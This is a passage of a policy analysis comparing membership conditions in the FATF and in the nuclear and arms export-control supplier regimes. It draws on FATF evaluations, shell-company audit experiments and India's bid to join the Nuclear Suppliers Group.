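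A practical argument for asking applicants to legislate first is that a government that wants a seat has a strong reason to pass an unpopular law, and loses part of that reason once it has the seat. Turkey, the clearest example, joined in 1991 and five years later still had no offence of laundering drug money. In September 1996 the FATF publicly warned financial institutions to take care in dealing with Turkey, and the Turkish parliament passed a law two months later. A condition set before entry might have produced the law sooner and without a public quarrel.

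Russia's admission shows how quickly a strategically important country could go from the FATF's blacklist to membership. In June 2000 the FATF put Russia on its list of countries that were not cooperating against money laundering. Russia's new law took effect in early 2002, and the FATF removed it from the list that October. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Plenary Report* (2003) records that Russia and South Africa joined eight months later, in June 2003, after positive first evaluations.

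Russia's speedy admission is consistent with two explanations. The prospect of membership may have persuaded a large country to change its laws, as the FATF intended. The FATF may also have been keen to admit Russia and read its evaluation generously.

### The procedure today

The written procedure has since become more detailed, and the FATF was still publishing it in September 2025. A country that passes the test of strategic importance goes through these steps:

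1. **Ministerial commitment.** A minister, or someone at the same political level, writes to endorse the Recommendations and the method that the FATF uses to assess them. The country agrees to undergo a mutual evaluation, to submit follow-up reports and to take an active part in the FATF's work.
2. **High-level visit.** The FATF's president, senior delegates and staff meet ministers, members of parliament and officials. They check that the commitment is real and that the country could pass an evaluation within three years.
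3. **Observer status.** After reading the report of the visit, the Plenary may invite the country to attend as an observer. If it decides against this, it may appoint a contact group of members to work with the country and advise on when to invite it.
4. **Mutual evaluation and decision.** Assessors examine the country's laws and how well they work. The members then decide whether to admit it.

For the visit, the FATF names five Recommendations as examples of those essential to a strong system. Recommendation 3 requires countries to make money laundering a crime, and Recommendation 5 requires the same for terrorist financing. Recommendation 10 covers customer checks, Recommendation 11 covers record-keeping, and Recommendation 20 covers the reporting of suspicious transactions. Three of the five match what applicants needed around 2000. Recommendation 5 came later, with the FATF's work on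 terrorist financing.

The current conditions are more lenient in one respect. The older ones required certain laws from the start, but a country can now become an observer if it looks able to reach a satisfactory level within three years, and can watch how the members work while it finishes legislating. It must still undergo the evaluation before it becomes a member, which the founders did not have to do.

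In the commitment letter, the applicant also endorses the Recommendations "as amended from time to time", so it accepts in advance any changes that the members make before it has a vote. An applicant to the FATF can at least attend meetings as an observer, which Britain and Norway could not do when the European Community's members agreed their fisheries policy.

Two recent changes affect applicants, though all of these steps still apply. The new guest scheme gives some countries a temporary seat but not membership. The FATF has also begun its fifth round of reviews, using a method that gives more weight to results, so an applicant examined now faces a harder test than one examined ten years ago.

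### India, 2006 to 2010

India's money-laundering law came into force in 2005, and the FATF made India an observer the following year. Assessors visited in late 2009. The FATF adopted their report on 24 June 2010 and admitted India the next day.

At the time, the FATF treated six rules as the core of its standard. It rated India only "partially compliant" on most of them, including those on the laundering offence, customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports. The FATF admitted India on the basis of its action plan for closing the gaps. Three years later, in June 2013, the FATF judged that India had made enough progress on the core rules to leave the follow-up process.

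The conditions for India were stricter on paper than anything the founders had faced, but the FATF let India do part of the work after it joined, as the founders had done. The FATF had reason to be flexible because it wanted a country of more than a billion people to be bound by its rules. A small country with the same ratings would have had less bargaining power and might have failed the test of strategic importance.

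The outcome also weakens the argument for insisting on full compliance before entry. India kept its promises within about three years of joining, while Turkey needed a public warning after five. The action plan may explain the difference, since India joined with a list of specific problems to fix and had to report regularly on its progress. But two countries are too few to settle the matter, and India also had its own reasons to cut off money to terrorist groups.

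### Indonesia, 2018 to 2023

Indonesia took longer. The FATF blacklisted it in 2001, removed it from the list in 2005, and placed it under special monitoring again from 2010 to 2015. Indonesia became an observer in June 2018, when nearly every other G20 country already belonged to the FATF. The pandemic then delayed the assessors' visit until 2022.

In February 2023 the members adopted the evaluation of Indonesia, which they had ordered because it had asked to join. The FATF (2023) concluded that Indonesia's strong legal, regulatory and institutional framework had produced robust technical compliance in several areas. It also wanted Indonesia to recover more criminal assets, supervise firms according to their risk and punish breaches more severely.

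India had received its seat a day after its review. Indonesia waited eight months after its own and joined in October 2023, more than five years after becoming an observer. Since 2013 the FATF has rated countries on effectiveness as well as on their laws, so it assessed Indonesia differently from India. The longer wait therefore does not show that Indonesia was treated unfairly. Its review mostly criticised results, which take longer to improve than laws.

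The long wait for membership could have hurt Indonesia, but it had been passing laws to meet the FATF's rules since 2002, under pressure from the blacklist. It had followed those rules for twenty years before membership gave it a vote on them.

### When a founder falls short

A money launderer can set up a company, open a bank account in its name and keep his own name off every document. The FATF therefore expects governments to be able to find out quickly who really owns or controls a company, known as its "beneficial owner". The United States has long been weak in this area. American states register companies, and for many years almost none of them asked who the beneficial owner was.

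The FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2006 and again in 2016. The 2016 review also gave it the lowest possible mark for results in this area. The United States remained a full member throughout, and an American official held the FATF's presidency in 2018–19.

At the start of 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024. The FATF raised the US rating to "largely compliant" that March, almost eighteen years after the first poor rating.

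A year later, in March 2025, the Treasury's FinCEN issued a rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from the new reporting duty. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners. The rule removed more than 99 per cent of the about 32 million companies originally covered.

The Treasury defended the change as relief for small businesses, and many owners had complained about the paperwork and heavy penalties. Since 2022, the FATF's rule on company ownership, Recommendation 24, has also let a country use another mechanism instead of a central register if it gives the authorities equally efficient access to the information. The United States could argue that its banks collect much of this information from their customers. That argument would be hard to win, because banks were already collecting ownership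 details before the register opened, and the FATF kept the country's rating at non-compliant until the new law took effect.

A new applicant might well have been admitted despite the same gap, because Recommendation 24 is not one of the five that the FATF names for applicants. The gap on ownership alone therefore does not show that the United States would fail the test it applies to others.

Recommendation 10, which covers customer checks and is on the list, provides the stronger comparison. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States only partially compliant with it, partly because American banks did not yet have to identify the people who owned or controlled their corporate customers. The FATF raised that rating in 2020, after a new rule for banks took effect.

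In that round of reviews, a rating below "largely compliant" on any one of the same five Recommendations also put a member into enhanced follow-up, which means reporting back more often and under closer supervision. The United States went into enhanced follow-up and kept its vote. An applicant with the same rating might have had to wait for membership, though India's admission suggests that a large country might not have.

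Austria, another founder, came closer to losing its seat. It allowed savings accounts identified only by a password, which plainly broke the rule on identifying customers. In February 2000 the FATF announced that it would suspend Austria in June unless the government committed to abolishing these accounts. Austria introduced a bill and kept its membership. So the FATF was willing to threaten a founder, at least a small one breaking one of its oldest rules. It never went that far with the United States, whose failing was less central to the standard and whose departure would have done the FATF much more harm.

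### The reply that everyone faces the same rules

A defender of the FATF can fairly say that no country can comply with a standard before it exists, and that the FATF has reviewed the founders repeatedly since. India, which joined later, did rather well in its next full review, in 2024. It went into regular follow-up, a lighter regime than the one the United States, a founder, entered in 2016, so the reviewers evidently did not reserve good results for founders.

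The current rules on reviews also aim at equal treatment, so the FATF assesses founders against its present standards rather than the 1990 text. In its fifth-round procedures, the FATF (2022) says that every country should face the standards in force when its written submission on technical compliance is due. If the FATF changes a Recommendation after that date, it checks the country against the new version during follow-up.

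This answers the charge that founders live under easier rules. It is a weaker answer to the point about timing, because each time the standard rises, sitting members get more time to catch up without losing their votes. The FATF adopted eight new Recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001. In the self-assessment of 2002–03, which covered seven of them, only France and Italy out of 29 members reported full compliance with all seven, according to Jackson. Most of the others were close, including the United States and Britain with six each, and nobody expected them to leave while they finished.

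A new body could reduce this difference without lowering its standard. It could put its founders through the same evaluation as applicants, with the same three years to pass, and publish the results. Alternatively, it could offer applicants the same terms the founders had, a seat in return for a plan with deadlines, and suspend any member that missed its deadlines. The second approach is riskier where decisions need consensus, because a new member that broke its promises could block its own suspension. The body would have to exclude that member from the vote, and its founders would have to accept the same rule.

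## Whether the FATF's assessments measure laws or less money laundering

Every applicant for a seat in the FATF has to undergo a mutual evaluation, so what the assessors measure helps to decide who gets in. They can read a country's laws and see some of how its police, courts and supervisors apply them, but they can't see how much money criminals launder there. The United Nations' often-quoted estimate of laundering worldwide is 2 to 5 per cent of annual global output, so the amount could double and still fall within that range.

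### How an evaluation produces 51 grades

The assessors start with the country's risks, such as which crimes bring in money and how much of the economy runs on cash. The country sends a written account of its laws. The assessors then visit, usually for about two weeks, to question officials, bankers and others. They draft a report with two sets of grades, and the members discuss and adopt the report.

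The first set has 40 grades, one for technical compliance with each Recommendation. The FATF (2022) explains in its manual for assessors that these mainly concern the country's legal and institutional framework and the powers and procedures of its authorities. Most of the evidence is therefore in documents. The possible grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant, and the FATF treats the top two as satisfactory.

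The second set has 11 grades for effectiveness, one for each of the "immediate outcomes" that a good system should achieve. One outcome is that supervisors make banks follow the rules, and another is that courts convict launderers. Assessors look at statistics, case files and interviews. The grades are high, substantial, moderate and low, and again the top two are satisfactory. "Moderate" means that the country needs major improvements, according to a guide by the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.

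To assess technical compliance, for example, assessors check whether the law requires someone to record who really owns a company. To assess effectiveness, they check whether a detective can get the owner's name quickly and whether that name is likely to be right.

The effectiveness grades are the closest thing the FATF has to a result condition, but most of them measure what the authorities do, which may not reduce crime. If convictions for laundering double in five years, the police may have improved, or there may have been twice as much laundering to find. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) argued that nobody can properly assess these systems without explicit objectives. But an objective such as "less laundering" is of little use to an assessor who cannot measure it.

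Private rankings have the same limit. *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025) explains that the index covers a country's vulnerability to money laundering and its capacity to resist it, and does not attempt to measure how much laundering occurs. The world average improved from 5.30 to 5.28 on a ten-point scale in 2025, which was not a statistically significant change.

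### How closely the two sets of grades agree

Countries do much better on laws than on results. In a stocktake published in April 2022, when 120 of 205 jurisdictions had been assessed in the latest round, the FATF (2022) put satisfactory technical compliance at 76 per cent, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The trade site CoinGeek puts the equivalent figure for effectiveness at 21 per cent. On company ownership, 52 per cent of jurisdictions had adequate laws and 9 per cent got substantial results from them. The private sector's own precautions earned only a low or moderate grade in 97 per cent of jurisdictions.

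The 76 per cent for laws is a little high for a comparison with effectiveness, because the FATF used each country's newest grades for technical compliance but took effectiveness grades from the original evaluation. A country that passes a missing law can have its technical grade raised within a year or two, while its effectiveness grades normally stand until the next full evaluation. Botswana, an extreme case, had satisfactory grades on 2 of the 40 Recommendations in 2017 and on 32 by January 2023, according to the FATF (2025) table of ratings. None of its 11 effectiveness grades was satisfactory in 2017, and the table still shows those grades.

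A fairer comparison uses grades that the same assessors gave at the same time. In a convenience sample of the table's first thirty jurisdictions alphabetically, from Albania to Cape Verde, about 65 per cent of Recommendations and 20 per cent of outcomes had satisfactory grades at the original evaluations. Timing therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

Within this sample, the correlation between a jurisdiction's number of satisfactory laws and its number of satisfactory outcomes is about 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Knowing how well a place did on its laws would therefore account for somewhat less than a third of the variation in its results. This is a rough calculation from thirty cases, and it weights every Recommendation equally, although some matter far more than others. A few of the cases show how far apart the two can be:

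| Jurisdiction and year of evaluation | Satisfactory laws (of 40) | Satisfactory outcomes (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, 2020 | 39 | 7 |
| British Virgin Islands, 2024 | 36 | 0 |
| Antigua and Barbuda, 2018 | 32 | 0 |
| Canada, 2016 | 29 | 5 |
| Australia, 2015 | 24 | 5 |
| Cape Verde, 2019 | 24 | 0 |

No jurisdiction in the sample with fewer than 24 satisfactory laws had more than two satisfactory outcomes. Decent laws therefore seem necessary for good results but not enough to guarantee them. But the two sets of grades aren't independent, because assessors who have just found a gap in a country's laws are likely to mark down its results too.

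The sample includes four founders: Australia, Austria, Belgium and Canada. They averaged 27 satisfactory grades on laws, against 26 for the other countries in the sample, and 4.3 satisfactory grades on outcomes, against 1.9. The FATF's stocktake shows a similar gap on one outcome, understanding risk. Over 80 per cent of FATF members had a satisfactory grade for it, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belonged only to a regional body.

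Founders and other members get better results than outsiders by the FATF's own measure. This may be because their governments are richer and have longer practice. Assessors may also find it easier to give credit to a system that works like their own. The grades can't be used to separate these explanations, because the assessors who might be biased are the ones who award them.

### Asking for an anonymous company

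International rules require anyone who sets up a shell company, which has no real business of its own, to know the customer. Researchers can test this rule by trying to break it instead of asking officials. In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) describes doing this almost single-handed.

Sharman wrote to 54 firms that sell such companies, in 22 countries, posing as a consultant who wanted confidentiality and low taxes. A firm failed his test if it would form a company without any documents proving his identity. Of the 45 firms that gave him a usable reply, 17 failed. He bought an English company this way. Getting a bank account was harder, and only five firms offered one without certified identification.

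Findley, Nielson and Sharman then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. For *Global Shell Games*, they sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries under the names of 21 invented consultants. They found the providers through web searches, since many countries keep no list of them. In the basic version of the e-mail, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government purchasing, worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia, or offered to pay extra for secrecy. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the e-mails.

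Of the providers that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identification. For each group of countries, the researchers calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to find one that asked for none. A higher number is better because it means such providers are harder to find.

| | Sharman's first trial: firms that asked for no documents | Larger experiment: approaches needed for one such offer |
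|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 4 of 28 | 25.2 |
| Poorer countries | not compared | 12 |
| Rich OECD countries | 13 of 17 | 7.8 |

Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States were among the FATF founders that wrote the rule, but they ranked near the bottom in applying it. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made an improper offer. Some other rich countries did better, as Denmark also had a clean record and Spain, another founder, ranked well above the middle.

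American firms mostly ignored the e-mails, but among those that answered, 41.5 per cent asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Caution about suspicious customers probably explains little of the silence. The researchers sent every silent firm a harmless note asking whether it was still in business, and more than 90 per cent ignored that too.

Providers also took little notice of warning signs. In the international sample, the apparently corrupt official needed 11.3 approaches and the harmless Scandinavian or New Zealander needed 11.5, but the suspected terrorist financier needed 18.5. Telling providers what the FATF's rules were made no measurable difference.

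#### How the tests compare with the official grades

Sharman (2014), in a post also called *Global Shell Games*, reported "almost no correspondence" between how providers in a country behaved and the country's FATF rating on the relevant rule. That is damaging for the older ratings. But the team sent the first e-mails in 2010 and 2011, before the FATF graded effectiveness separately, so the finding doesn't show whether the newer grades would predict behaviour any better.

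*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results of the first experiment with a score for each jurisdiction's 2010 rules on financial secrecy and money laundering. Providers tended to behave better where the rules were stricter, but the rules accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation between jurisdictions. The United States was the largest exception, with providers who behaved far worse than its rules would suggest. The relation may be weak partly because the score covers many rules unrelated to company formation.

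Findley and colleagues also repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new approaches. Firms made an offer without requiring identification in 10 per cent of cases, up from 8.7 per cent, and demanded certified documents in 5.6 per cent, down from 9.7 per cent. The two lists of firms differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but the figures show no clear improvement. Meanwhile, several governments had opened public registers of company owners. Britain's accepted names without proof, including an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

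#### What the tests say about likeness

A body that chose members for their resemblance to the founders would have admitted Canada and Australia and turned away the Cayman Islands, even though Cayman providers were much harder to fool than Canadian or Australian ones.

The tests reflect better on written standards than on the founders. According to Sharman, nearly all the offshore centres regulated the firms that sold companies, while Britain and the United States, two of the main sponsors of the FATF's rule, did not at that time. The rule needs such regulation in order to work. A form condition such as "license and inspect company providers" might have predicted behaviour rather well if someone had applied it to the founders too.

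Findley and colleagues accept that the havens' progress was probably due largely to pressure from the FATF and the United States. If so, the experiments suggest that outside pressure can work, and also that those who applied it should not be complacent.

The experiments also cover only one part of the system. The researchers tried to buy a company and recorded what the seller asked to see. This does not show whether the same country's banks would have stopped the money, whether its police would have answered a foreign request, or how much crime passed through its companies. Web searches for sellers miss lawyers who don't advertise, and a launderer may use one of them. A haven with careful company agents may still have negligent banks. The British Virgin Islands did rather well with Sharman's e-mails in the years before its assessors rated none of its outcomes satisfactory. The experiments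 can refute the idea that founders are always better, but they cannot rank whole countries.

### The same rule in a poorer economy

It costs a company seller little to ask a foreign consultant for a scan of his passport. Poorer countries had a better record, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman concluded that the rule was affordable and that rich countries lacked the will to apply it. That seems right for company sellers, who have few customers and charge each one hundreds of dollars. It is less true of rules that apply to everyone with a bank account.

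Suppose that checking a new customer costs a bank five dollars in staff time. The bank will quickly earn that back on an account holding 2,000 dollars, but it may never do so on one holding 20 dollars, so it makes commercial sense to turn the customer away. South Africa faced a real problem of this kind when it tightened its rules in 2003. Banks had to verify where customers lived, and many people in townships and villages had no utility bill or formal address. The government had to exempt basic accounts from that requirement the following year.

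A strict rule can also defeat its purpose where most people use cash. Someone without an account pays in cash and sends money home through a friend, so no bank can spot suspicious payments. Small states face a further difficulty, because a unit that analyses suspicious transactions needs trained staff and secure computers however few reports it receives.

The FATF instructs assessors in its manual to take account of the cash economy, informal business and the number of people without bank accounts. These conditions may explain a poor grade but "should not be an excuse" for it, since the FATF holds every country to a universal standard. One argument for this is that launderers will use a weak bank even in a poor country, and a lower standard for poor countries would show them where to find one. But allowing for context in the assessment does not reduce what a country must spend to comply.

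#### Why poorer states adopted the rules anyway

Sharman's *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) asks why so many developing countries passed anti-money-laundering laws when the laws were costly and there was little evidence that they worked. He points to coercion through blacklists, imitation of respectable states, and competition for the confidence of foreign banks and investors. A government might pass a law for any of these reasons without having much laundering to fight.

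In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output when the FATF put it on the grey list, a public list of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. The true effect may be smaller, because these countries often have other troubles that frighten investors, and a statistical model can't account for all of them.

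A government under such pressure will do what gets it off the list fastest, and passing a law is faster than building a working court. This could help explain grades like Benin's. In 2021 its assessors found satisfactory laws on about half of the Recommendations but gave it the lowest possible mark on all eleven outcomes. The FATF offers a gentler explanation for many low grades, that governments have not had time to put new policies into practice. It also complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach and neglect results, which is unsurprising if countries are rewarded for ticking boxes.

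Banks abroad can make matters worse by withdrawing altogether. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of most of the money-transfer firms it served, including Dahabshiil, on which many Somali families relied because their country had almost no banks. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure. Banks that withdraw usually say the business earns too little to justify the risk. Fear of American penalties probably matters at least as much as the FATF's text. Only months before Barclays acted, the United States had taken 1.9 billion dollars in fines and other penalties from HSBC, another British bank.

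### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 the FATF responded to some of this by changing how it chooses which weak countries to examine for possible listing (FATF 2024). A country with poor enough grades now gets priority if it is an FATF member, if it is on the World Bank's high-income list and has more than two banks, or if its financial sector holds more than 10 billion dollars. The FATF will leave out countries the United Nations classes as least developed unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. The least developed countries it does examine can have two years to make progress before it decides whether to list them.

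The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the new round. This is sensible even on a narrow view of the FATF's purpose, because a country with only a few small banks is of little use for laundering very large sums. But the reform changes which countries are penalized, not the standard they are assessed against. A poor country that avoids the list still gets the same low grades, which foreign banks can read.

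In a second reform, in February 2025, the FATF revised Recommendation 1 so that precautions have to be "proportionate" to the risk. Countries must now allow and encourage banks to use simpler checks where the risk is low, and supervisors should watch for banks that do more than the rules require. The FATF issued new guidance on financial inclusion that June. A bank that opens a small savings account based on a village official's letter should now face less regulatory risk.

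It is too early to judge either reform by its results. The FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* page includes evaluations under the new method only from 2025 onwards, and the FATF normally gives a country time to improve after its evaluation before listing it. Results will be harder to achieve with the 2025 revision, because banks were already free to use simpler checks for many low-risk customers. They often didn't, because no bank has been fined for turning away a poor customer.

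The FATF does at least consider results when it compiles its lists. It put the British Virgin Islands on its grey list in June 2025, although the territory had satisfactory grades on 36 of the 40 Recommendations. The FATF can therefore penalise a place with good laws for failing to use them. By contrast, the five Recommendations it names for applicants all concern what the law requires, although applicants also undergo a full evaluation before the final decision.

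### Who should write the standard

Most countries that bear these costs are not FATF members. At the time of its 2022 stocktake, the FATF had 37 member countries and territories, and roughly 170 members of the nine regional bodies did not belong to it. The regional bodies attend as associate members, so a government in west Africa can express its views through one of them but can't block a decision.

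Participants in a roundtable at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank in London, raised the criticism that rich Western members dominate the FATF. The membership list only partly supports this. The FATF's members have about 59 per cent of the world's people, because they include China, India, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore, and each of them could in principle block a new rule. But the members also produce about 85 per cent of the world's output, almost none of the poorest countries are members, and the Western founders wrote the Recommendations on which everything since has built.

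The shell-company experiments give the critics a better argument than the membership list does. Findley and colleagues describe "double-standards" between large, rich FATF members and smaller, poorer states outside it. If the members had followed their own rule, outsiders would have less reason to want a say in it.

Stephenson argued in 2021 that wider control would instead weaken the standard. This could happen because some governments profit from secrecy, and some are run by people with stolen money to hide. The FATF decides by consensus, so one such government could block a rule that all the others wanted. Sharman's havens, for example, would probably have voted against the requirements that their company agents later followed so well.

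That reply is a strong argument against giving every state a veto, but a much weaker one against giving poorer states a larger voice. The exemptions for small savers would probably have come sooner if more of the people setting the standard had governed countries where most adults had no bank account. The members also cannot claim that keeping control has kept the standard high in practice, because for years it was easier to buy an anonymous company in London than in the Cayman Islands.

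## Why supplier regimes admit some states and refuse others

The supplier regimes publish nothing comparable to the FATF's grades, which let anyone see how a new member scored. Their members discuss applications in confidence and usually announce only the outcome, so outsiders must infer the reasons from the written admission factors, what governments say, and which states ended up in which group.

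### The written factors of the four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lists five membership factors in a description of itself that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms has four, which its secretariat sets out in *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization (WTO) guide to export rules. The Australia Group, on chemical and biological weapons, has the longest list. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has only a short statement of what its members tend to consider.

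| | Status conditions | Form conditions | Result conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSG** | Can supply controlled items or is a transit point for them; is party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement | Has adopted the group's Guidelines; has export controls based in law; where appropriate, has opened all its nuclear activities to inspection | Its controls give effect to the Guidelines; it complies fully with its treaties |
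| **MTCR** | None listed | Has export controls based in law that apply the regime's Guidelines | Enforces those controls effectively; would strengthen non-proliferation as a member |
| **Australia Group** | Makes, exports or tranships controlled items; is party to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons | Has adopted the group's Guidelines; controls every item on its lists; has licensing, penalties and channels for sharing information | Its controls are effective and it is willing to enforce them |
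| **Wassenaar** | Produces or exports arms or industrial equipment; adheres to non-proliferation treaties and regimes | Uses the arrangement's control lists as a reference for its own | Has "fully effective" export controls |

The NSG and the MTCR also look for a general commitment to non-proliferation. Each member can judge that commitment as it likes, so it fits none of the columns.

All four regimes expect a state to apply the members' lists or guidelines before it joins. Under the NSG's 2001 procedure, a government is eligible only once it has told the IAEA in writing that it will follow the Guidelines, according to *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. IDSA, a government-funded institute in New Delhi, argues India's side in that analysis. According to the IAEA document, such a declaration brings "no rights or privileges", so an applicant does much of the work of membership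 before it has any say in the rules.

When the Western committee CoCom closed in March 1994, its members kept using its control lists until its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was ready, according to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). A working group then drew up new lists. Russia, a former target of CoCom, entered the talks in September 1995, early enough to count as a founder. A country that joined twenty years later had to work from lists that others had written.

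Requiring applicants to adopt the members' control list is easier to defend than most requirements about the form of a state's export controls. If one member does not control exports of a certain machine tool, a buyer refused by the others can get it from that member. A common list is therefore a large part of what a supplier regime provides.

Some states became members before the treaty conditions existed. The Australia Group's founders could not have belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention when they first met, because it opened for signature eight years later.

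Members have also left out a condition that some of them would have failed. While revising the NSG's procedures around 2001, a working group considered adding a factor on the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. Many members supported the idea, but the group dropped it, partly, IDSA says, because some members had not ratified such a protocol and strongly opposed doing so. The protocol helps inspectors find out whether a country is hiding a weapons programme, so leaving it out probably made the standard a worse test of safety.

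It is also not always clear how binding the factors are. The summary that Wassenaar's members agreed in 1998 says that a state "must" meet the conditions to be admitted. The secretariat's later account calls them factors that members will take into consideration, "inter alia", which allows members to consider others.

### India and the nuclear treaty

The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could join in 1992 and keep their weapons. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. That would mean giving up its arsenal, which no Indian government has been willing to do.

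#### The trade exemption of 2008

Until 2008, staying outside the treaty also kept India out of most nuclear trade. In 1992 the NSG's members had agreed to make significant new nuclear sales to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. India would not open its military plants to inspectors.

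The United States and India announced in 2005 that they wanted to trade anyway. The NSG exempted India from the rule in September 2008, after what Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) calls a long and contentious debate. Members may now sell nuclear items to India for civilian plants under IAEA inspection. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, accept an Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls, follow the NSG's Guidelines and continue its moratorium on testing.

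IDSA counts 23 Indian power reactors running or under construction at the time. Six were already subject to inspection under earlier obligations, and India volunteered another eight, leaving nine exempt. The additional eight were a gain for inspectors, though India chose which reactors to offer.

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls, argues in *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan responded to the exemption by speeding up its production of bomb material. The first point holds if India's uranium is scarce. The second is harder to establish because, by IDSA's account, Pakistan had begun its second and third plutonium reactors by 2006, before the exemption.

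#### The application of 2016

In 2010 the United States said it would support India's entry to all four supplier regimes. The next year it circulated a "Food for Thought" paper in the NSG. According to Biswas, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, the paper held that members had to consider the membership factors but that an applicant did not have to satisfy each one. IDSA's *India and NSG* goes further and claims that India meets every factor, including the one on the treaty.

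India and Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. The members met in Seoul that June and approved neither application. China wanted the group to set criteria for all applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty before considering any one of them. Krepon wrote in *Club Membership* (2016) that China's support for Pakistan had complicated India's candidacy, and that hardly any other member seemed enthusiastic about Pakistan.

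The group then asked Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had just chaired it and later became head of the IAEA, to find terms for both. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. Five concerned separating civilian plants from military ones and keeping the civilian side open to inspection. The applicant would also promise not to test a nuclear device, describe its plans for supporting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and work towards disarmament. It would also agree to join a consensus of the other members on any later applicant outside the NPT, so that India could not use its new vote to keep Pakistan out.

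#### Did the draft suit only India?

The Arms Control Association objected that the draft required nothing of India beyond what it had promised in 2008. India could claim to have met all nine commitments already. Pakistan could meet the same commitments and join, but it would still need its own exemption to buy a reactor from most members, because the 1992 trade rule would continue to apply to it.

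A Pakistani government spokesman similarly said the reported criteria would be "clearly discriminatory", according to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017). An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine, described Pakistan as "equally-credentialed" and asked for transparent criteria.

That description is hard to accept. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad for years, and Pakistan's export record is the obvious safety reason for refusing the country. IDSA says there is no evidence that India tried to spread such technology, which is a little too generous. In 2004 the United States sanctioned two retired heads of India's nuclear power company over alleged dealings with Iran, though India denied the charge and Washington soon dropped it against one of them. Still, nothing in India's record compares with the Khan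 network.

None of the nine commitments in the draft covered past exports, the largest difference between the applicants. The draft left that to the NSG's general factors, but spelled out steps that India had already taken. It seems to have been written to fit India, much as founders write standards to fit themselves. The draft also required an Additional Protocol, which Argentina and Brazil had not signed, though both were NSG members. Unlike India, however, they had opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

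The members have still not agreed on terms of admission. The group had the same number of members in May 2026 as in 2016, and its text still listed the treaty as a factor in admitting states. India and Pakistan remain outside, although India keeps its trade exemption.

### The arguments over the treaty condition

A defender of the condition can point out that the treaty's duties serve much the same purpose as the NSG. Parties must not sell nuclear material to a non-nuclear state without inspection, and non-nuclear parties must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. A party caught breaking the treaty also faces legal consequences, unlike a state that breaks an informal promise to a supplier group.

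The condition also protects the bargain behind the NPT, under which more than 180 countries have given up nuclear weapons, partly in return for access to civilian technology. If India gets the trade, the weapons and a vote on the export rules, some of those countries may reasonably ask what they gained by signing. Hibbs reports that non-nuclear parties objected to the 2008 exemption at the treaty's review conferences in 2010 and 2015. He also says there is little evidence about whether they would do more than complain if India joined.

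The history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group counts against treating the Non-Proliferation Treaty as essential for membership. The founders created the group because they thought the treaty was not enough. It did not restrict sales of nuclear know-how, for example, and France was outside it. Some founders were prepared to admit other suppliers from outside the treaty, to show developing countries that the group was not a cartel. British papers from 1977 record a worry that such members would change the group's character.

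Long before France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, the other suppliers wanted it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group so that it would stop helping other countries get the bomb, which the treaty also required. Hibbs finds the same reasoning among India's supporters today. But the comparison is limited, because the suppliers expected France to join the treaty eventually, and it could do so without disarming. They cannot expect India to join, since it would have to give up its weapons.

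The NSG has already shown that it can admit a state that meets the NPT's aims before it joins the treaty. It admitted Argentina in April 1994, a month after an agreement opening all of Argentina's nuclear activities to inspection came into force. Argentina did not join the NPT until the following year. Brazil joined the NSG in 1996 and the NPT in 1998. The written factor now allows for this by accepting an "equivalent" agreement.

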